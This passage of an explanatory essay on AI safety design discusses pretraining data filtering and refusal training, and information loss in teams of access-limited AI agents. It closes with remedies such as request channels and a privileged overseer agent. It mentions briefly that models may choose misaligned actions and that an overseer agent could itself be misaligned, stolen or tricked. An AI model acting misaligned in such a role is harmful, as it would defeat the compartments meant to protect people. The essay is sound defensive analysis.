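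In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, by contrast, removing individual medical words made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions, although removing whole documents made it harder. The improvement held up over three training runs with different random seeds, and when the models learned to give a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. But it depended on hiding the words completely. A model that could still read the words during training but was not trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

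The researchers also tested recognition directly by training a simple program to identify medical words from a model's internal activity. The program worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models. So a model can lack medical knowledge and still recognize that a question is about medicine.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar insults

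Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the earlier ones, because the models had to make different distinctions. A model trained without medical text can refuse health questions by detecting words that were absent from its training data. This does not work for an insult such as "Nobody would miss you", which consists entirely of words that appear in harmless text. Recognizing that the sentence is cruel requires knowledge of how people use those words together.

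This would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling branches of medicine apart, since all of them were equally unfamiliar.

O'Brien and colleagues also thought that filtering removes facts better than tendencies, but their reason concerned how a model learns rather than what it can recognise. Both explanations support using filtering for specific knowledge and other methods for behaviour. There are exceptions to this advice. Removing text about AI made the models of Tice and colleagues somewhat less likely to choose misaligned actions, although adding good examples worked better.

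It is also unclear whether a model would detect requests about dangerous biology as unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, so most of its vocabulary was unfamiliar to the model. The developer of a vaccine assistant would remove only a narrow set of papers and keep much of ordinary virology. A request for help making a virus spread more easily would consist of familiar words, as an insult does, so the model might not detect it as unusual. Nobody seems to have tested refusal training on a model with such a narrow gap. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public.

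A safe assistant has to do more than refuse requests. The workers at Oak Ridge did not ask anyone whether the green water could hurt them. Similarly, a vaccine researcher might ask the assistant to tidy up some sequence data without suspecting that one of the mutations makes the virus more dangerous. The assistant could warn the researcher if it had the relevant knowledge, but would otherwise tidy up the data without mentioning the danger.

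### Three agents choose a vaccine

Companies increasingly give tasks to teams of AI agents. Access limits like those used for email assistants and databases may let each agent see only some of the documents. The team can then fail even when its members together have all the information they need.

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Suppose three agents are advising a health ministry on whether to buy vaccine A or vaccine B, and every advantage counts equally. All three know that B needs only one dose and has few side effects. Each also knows one advantage of A that the others do not.

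| | Known advantages of A | Known advantages of B | Preferred vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Cheap | One dose, few side effects | B |
| Agent 2 | Needs no refrigeration | One dose, few side effects | B |
| Agent 3 | Works well in old people | One dose, few side effects | B |
| All three together | 3 | 2 | A |

If the agents simply vote, B wins unanimously. If they put all their facts together, A wins by three advantages to two.

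In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers split the information into a hidden profile, about 18% did. The students could tell each other everything, but they mostly discussed what they already had in common.

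Part of the reason is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, and *n* people know it, then

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3, an advantage of B that all three agents know comes up in 66% of discussions, while each advantage of A comes up in 30%. All three advantages of A come up in only 0.3³, or about 3%, of discussions. Even with *p* = 0.8, all three come up in only about half. In real groups, people who find that everyone agrees with them also see little reason to keep talking.

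Language models have had the same difficulty. For *HiddenBench* (2025), Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado gave 65 such problems to teams of agents built on 15 different models. The teams found the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 81% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents tended to settle on whatever answer the shared facts suggested, without considering that other agents might know something they hadn't mentioned. Larger teams did worse, and a model's reasoning ability when working alone poorly predicted how well a team of its copies would do.

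Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at asking each other questions. When nothing is confidential, there is also an easy solution: a program can make every agent list all its facts before the discussion starts. Access limits rule this out. If agent 1 may not reveal the price of vaccine A because the manufacturer's offer is confidential, the other agents won't learn of that advantage, however skilfully they discuss the options.

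Agents that must keep some information secret may also share too little of the rest, as GPT-5 did in the *CI-Work* office tests. The *HiddenBench* teams had no secrets to keep, so a team under real access limits could well do worse than they did.

### Getting a fact to whoever needs it

The most obvious remedy is to let people and agents ask for the information they lack. The Manhattan Project allowed this. In 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory agreed on what Los Alamos and Chicago could tell each other and who could do so. Anyone who needed information outside such an agreement could apply to the project's senior officers. A company could likewise let an agent request a document and have a person or a program decide whether to provide it.

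A request channel helps only those who know that something is missing. It would not have helped the workers at Oak Ridge, who did not know there was anything to ask. Filtered models may do better, since Rathi and Radford's could recognize questions about the missing subject. A developer could have the model pass such questions to a specialist, or to a version with the missing knowledge, instead of refusing or guessing. This would take time and staff, and an attacker could learn what the developer had removed by watching which questions the model passed on. This approach would also miss the researcher's mutation if nothing about the data seemed unfamiliar.

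An overseer with wider access can step in without being asked. Segrè and Feynman did this at Oak Ridge, because they knew about the hazard and went to look for it. In a team of agents, one agent could be allowed to read everything the others can, and step in when facts held by different agents need to be combined. In *HiddenBench*, a single agent with all the facts did far better than a team that had to pool them, which supports this arrangement.

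But the overseer then holds everything that the compartments were meant to keep apart. Anyone who steals or tricks it gets all of that knowledge, and if the overseer itself is misaligned, the restrictions on the other agents achieve much less. A developer can reduce the danger by giving the overseer no tools, no contact with outsiders and no memory between tasks. The developer could also limit it to a few fixed messages, such as "stop" or "ask a person to check", but the other agents would then have instructions without reasons, as the colonel wanted for Oak Ridge. They might obey in the case the overseer had seen and make the same mistake in the next one.

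An organisation can sometimes share a conclusion and keep the evidence secret. A watchlist, for example, lets a border officer stop a traveller without knowing which source the name came from. Cryptographers have also developed ways for two organisations to compare lists and learn only which names appear on both. The CIA and the FBI could have used such a system to find the names they had in common without opening their files to each other. But someone who receives only a name cannot judge how good the evidence is, so mistakes are hard to notice and innocent people get stopped. Comparing lists also finds only the exact kinds of match that someone thought to look for, so it could have matched Mihdhar's name but not shown that a visa, a meeting and a bombing were connected.

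For a single model such as the vaccine assistant, the closest equivalent is to teach it the signs of danger without the methods. Feynman told the engineers how neutrons behave in water, which they needed to know to keep the plant safe, but not how to build a bomb. A developer could similarly remove laboratory protocols but keep text that explains which kinds of changes to a virus call for caution and when to consult a biosafety officer. A keyword filter would do this badly, because warnings use the same words as the work they warn about. The developer would need specialists to choose or write the safety material and add it after filtering. Some of it would inevitably help an attacker work out where to look, so the specialists would have to decide whether each warning helps careful people more than it helps dangerous ones.
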